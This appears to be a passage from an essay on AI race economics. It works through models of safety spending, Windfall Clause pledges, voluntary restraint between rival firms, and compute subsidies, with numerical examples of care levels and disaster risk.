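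In Gan's model, setting a constant share early works well only without spillovers, meaning that safety research doesn't also advance capability. Choosing the share beforehand raised the risk by at most 0.15 percentage points across ten versions without spillovers, but could raise it by as much as 5.9 points in the three versions with them. Safety work that also speeds up capability causes less delay, so a regulator who had known about the spillovers could have required more of it for the same cost to customers.

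### Giving up profit in a race

The developer in Gan's model has no competitors, but it may not deliver any capability more than 12 months late. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study a race between firms in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, and ask whether firms would be more careful if the winner had promised to give away part of its prize.

In their model, each firm chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, and more care slows it down. The firm with the highest score, its ability minus its care, builds the technology first. The winner's level of care is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. Winning safely is worth 1 to a firm. A competitor's safe win is worth less, depending on enmity, which is how much the firms dislike losing to each other. At an enmity of 0.5, it is worth half as much.

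Suppose there are two such firms and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a care level of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to the rival and losing only 0.25, so the rival would cut its care and win. If the leader chooses 0.4, the rival gets about 0.2 whether it wins or loses, so it has no reason to undercut. The leader therefore settles on 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

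A pledge changes this because the loser also gets some benefit from the winner's donations. The next table assumes both firms value a donated dollar at 80 percent of a dollar of their own profit.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Value to the leader | Value to its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 9.8% | 57% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65.2% | None | 0.87 | 0.70 |

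The leader gains from giving money away because it would probably have lost the whole prize to a disaster. But the pledge has to be large. The Windfall Clause's illustrative rates would take 9.8 percent of a $5 trillion profit (second row), which hardly changes the risk.

Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to pledge their winnings to donations when the race is more dangerous. In their main example, two firms that don't yet know who will lead face a 23 percent chance of disaster. Both would pledge the entire prize if they valued a donated dollar at about 60 percent of a dollar of their own profit. With five firms, the paper's formulas give a 45 percent chance of disaster, and the firms would make the same pledge even if they valued a donated dollar at only a third of a dollar of profit.

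Learning who is ahead doesn't usually end the agreement. The leader in the table would still prefer pledging everything to having no pledge, although it would rather pledge 65.2 percent. A leader so far ahead that it could already be fully careful without losing its lead would have no selfish reason to join.

In the model, the pledge takes effect only if every firm signs, so no firm can refuse to sign, keep its winnings and still benefit from a safer race. The model also assumes that the winner will pay. But firms sign to make the race safer, and once one has won safely, it gains much more by keeping the money than by paying. This is a serious problem for any pledge that only the company and a friendly recipient can enforce, because OpenAI replaced its profit cap long before it had a windfall to hand over.

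In this model, a law requiring a minimum level of care would reduce the risk without anyone giving up profit. If neither firm could go below 0.7, the leader could choose 0.9 without its rival undercutting it, and the chance of disaster would fall to 10 percent. A spending minimum would have the same effect only if the spending produced that level of care.

### Who controls the windfall

The forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that a pledge to donate profits would make chief executives race harder. A founder who owns 10 percent of a company normally has 10 percent of its profits to spend. If the company must donate half its profits, the founder's own share falls to 5 percent, but he may also get to choose which good causes receive the donated half. He couldn't spend that money on himself, but he could use it to promote his political views on an enormous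 scale. Many technology executives would find it intolerable for a rival with opposite views to have that power.

Bova and colleagues' model can represent this objection. Their result depends on both firms valuing the donations equally. Suppose instead that the winner values them as much as its own profit, because its chief executive chose the causes, while the loser values them 20 percent as much. A pledge by the winner to donate half the prize, meant to calm the race, then raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 69 percent.

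A commenter replied that O'Keefe and colleagues' proposals would send the money to a trust outside the developer's control. The post's author answered that he knew of no firm that had set up a legally binding trust of this kind, and that he expected management to heavily influence who ran it. He also doubted that board oversight would help much, since many technology boards are weak. The commenter is right about the design of the Clause, but the author's objection is a fair warning about pledges whose details the company settles later, such as Anthropic's promised fund.

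The author proposes naming the recipients in advance, preferably the same ones for every firm. With an equal cash payment to everybody, a chief executive could not choose who gets the money. A tax would also solve the problem, because legislators would decide how to spend the money whichever company won.

### When rivals would slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a law requiring it. In their model, each firm can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

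When both start level with safety, keeping pace with it is at least as profitable for them as racing if:

Yearly risk from racing ≥ (1 − speed of safety progress) × growth in profit from racing

In the model, two firms can either race at top speed or keep pace with safety progress, which is slower. Suppose each firm's profit would grow 8 percent a year if both raced, and safety advances at half of top speed. Keeping pace is then the better choice for both once the yearly risk reaches 4 percent. If better research raised safety's speed to three-quarters of top speed, a 2 percent risk would be enough. Safety money can therefore make restraint more attractive as well as reduce the danger directly, although the model takes safety's speed as given and doesn't cover who pays for it.

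A flat tax on all profit wouldn't change this comparison, because it would shrink the profits from racing and from restraint in the same proportion. A tax whose rate rose with profit might favour restraint, because it would take a larger share of the extra profit that racing brings.

Two firms may race even when both would do better by slowing down, because each expects the other to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when risk is low and hold back when it is high, but at intermediate levels they may do either. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, but racing remains possible in the model even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

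A government might subsidize compute for the more careful developer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, simulated competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance. Subsidies often made the outcome safer when the developer receiving them was much more careful than its competitors, but could often do harm when it was only somewhat more careful. This is probably because a stronger competitor pushes the others to cut safety, and a small difference in caution doesn't make up for that. Reserving the subsidized compute for safety research would help only partly, because the developer could move its own chips from safety to capability.

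Restraint is also harder when firms can hide their progress. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's new capabilities stay secret until it deploys them, so it can build a lead before its rival responds. The longer the rival takes to respond, the more tempting it is to break an informal truce. Prompt disclosure of what a developer's internal models can do would reduce that temptation. A yearly report of safety spending would do much less, because a developer could meet its spending minimum every year while secretly getting ahead.
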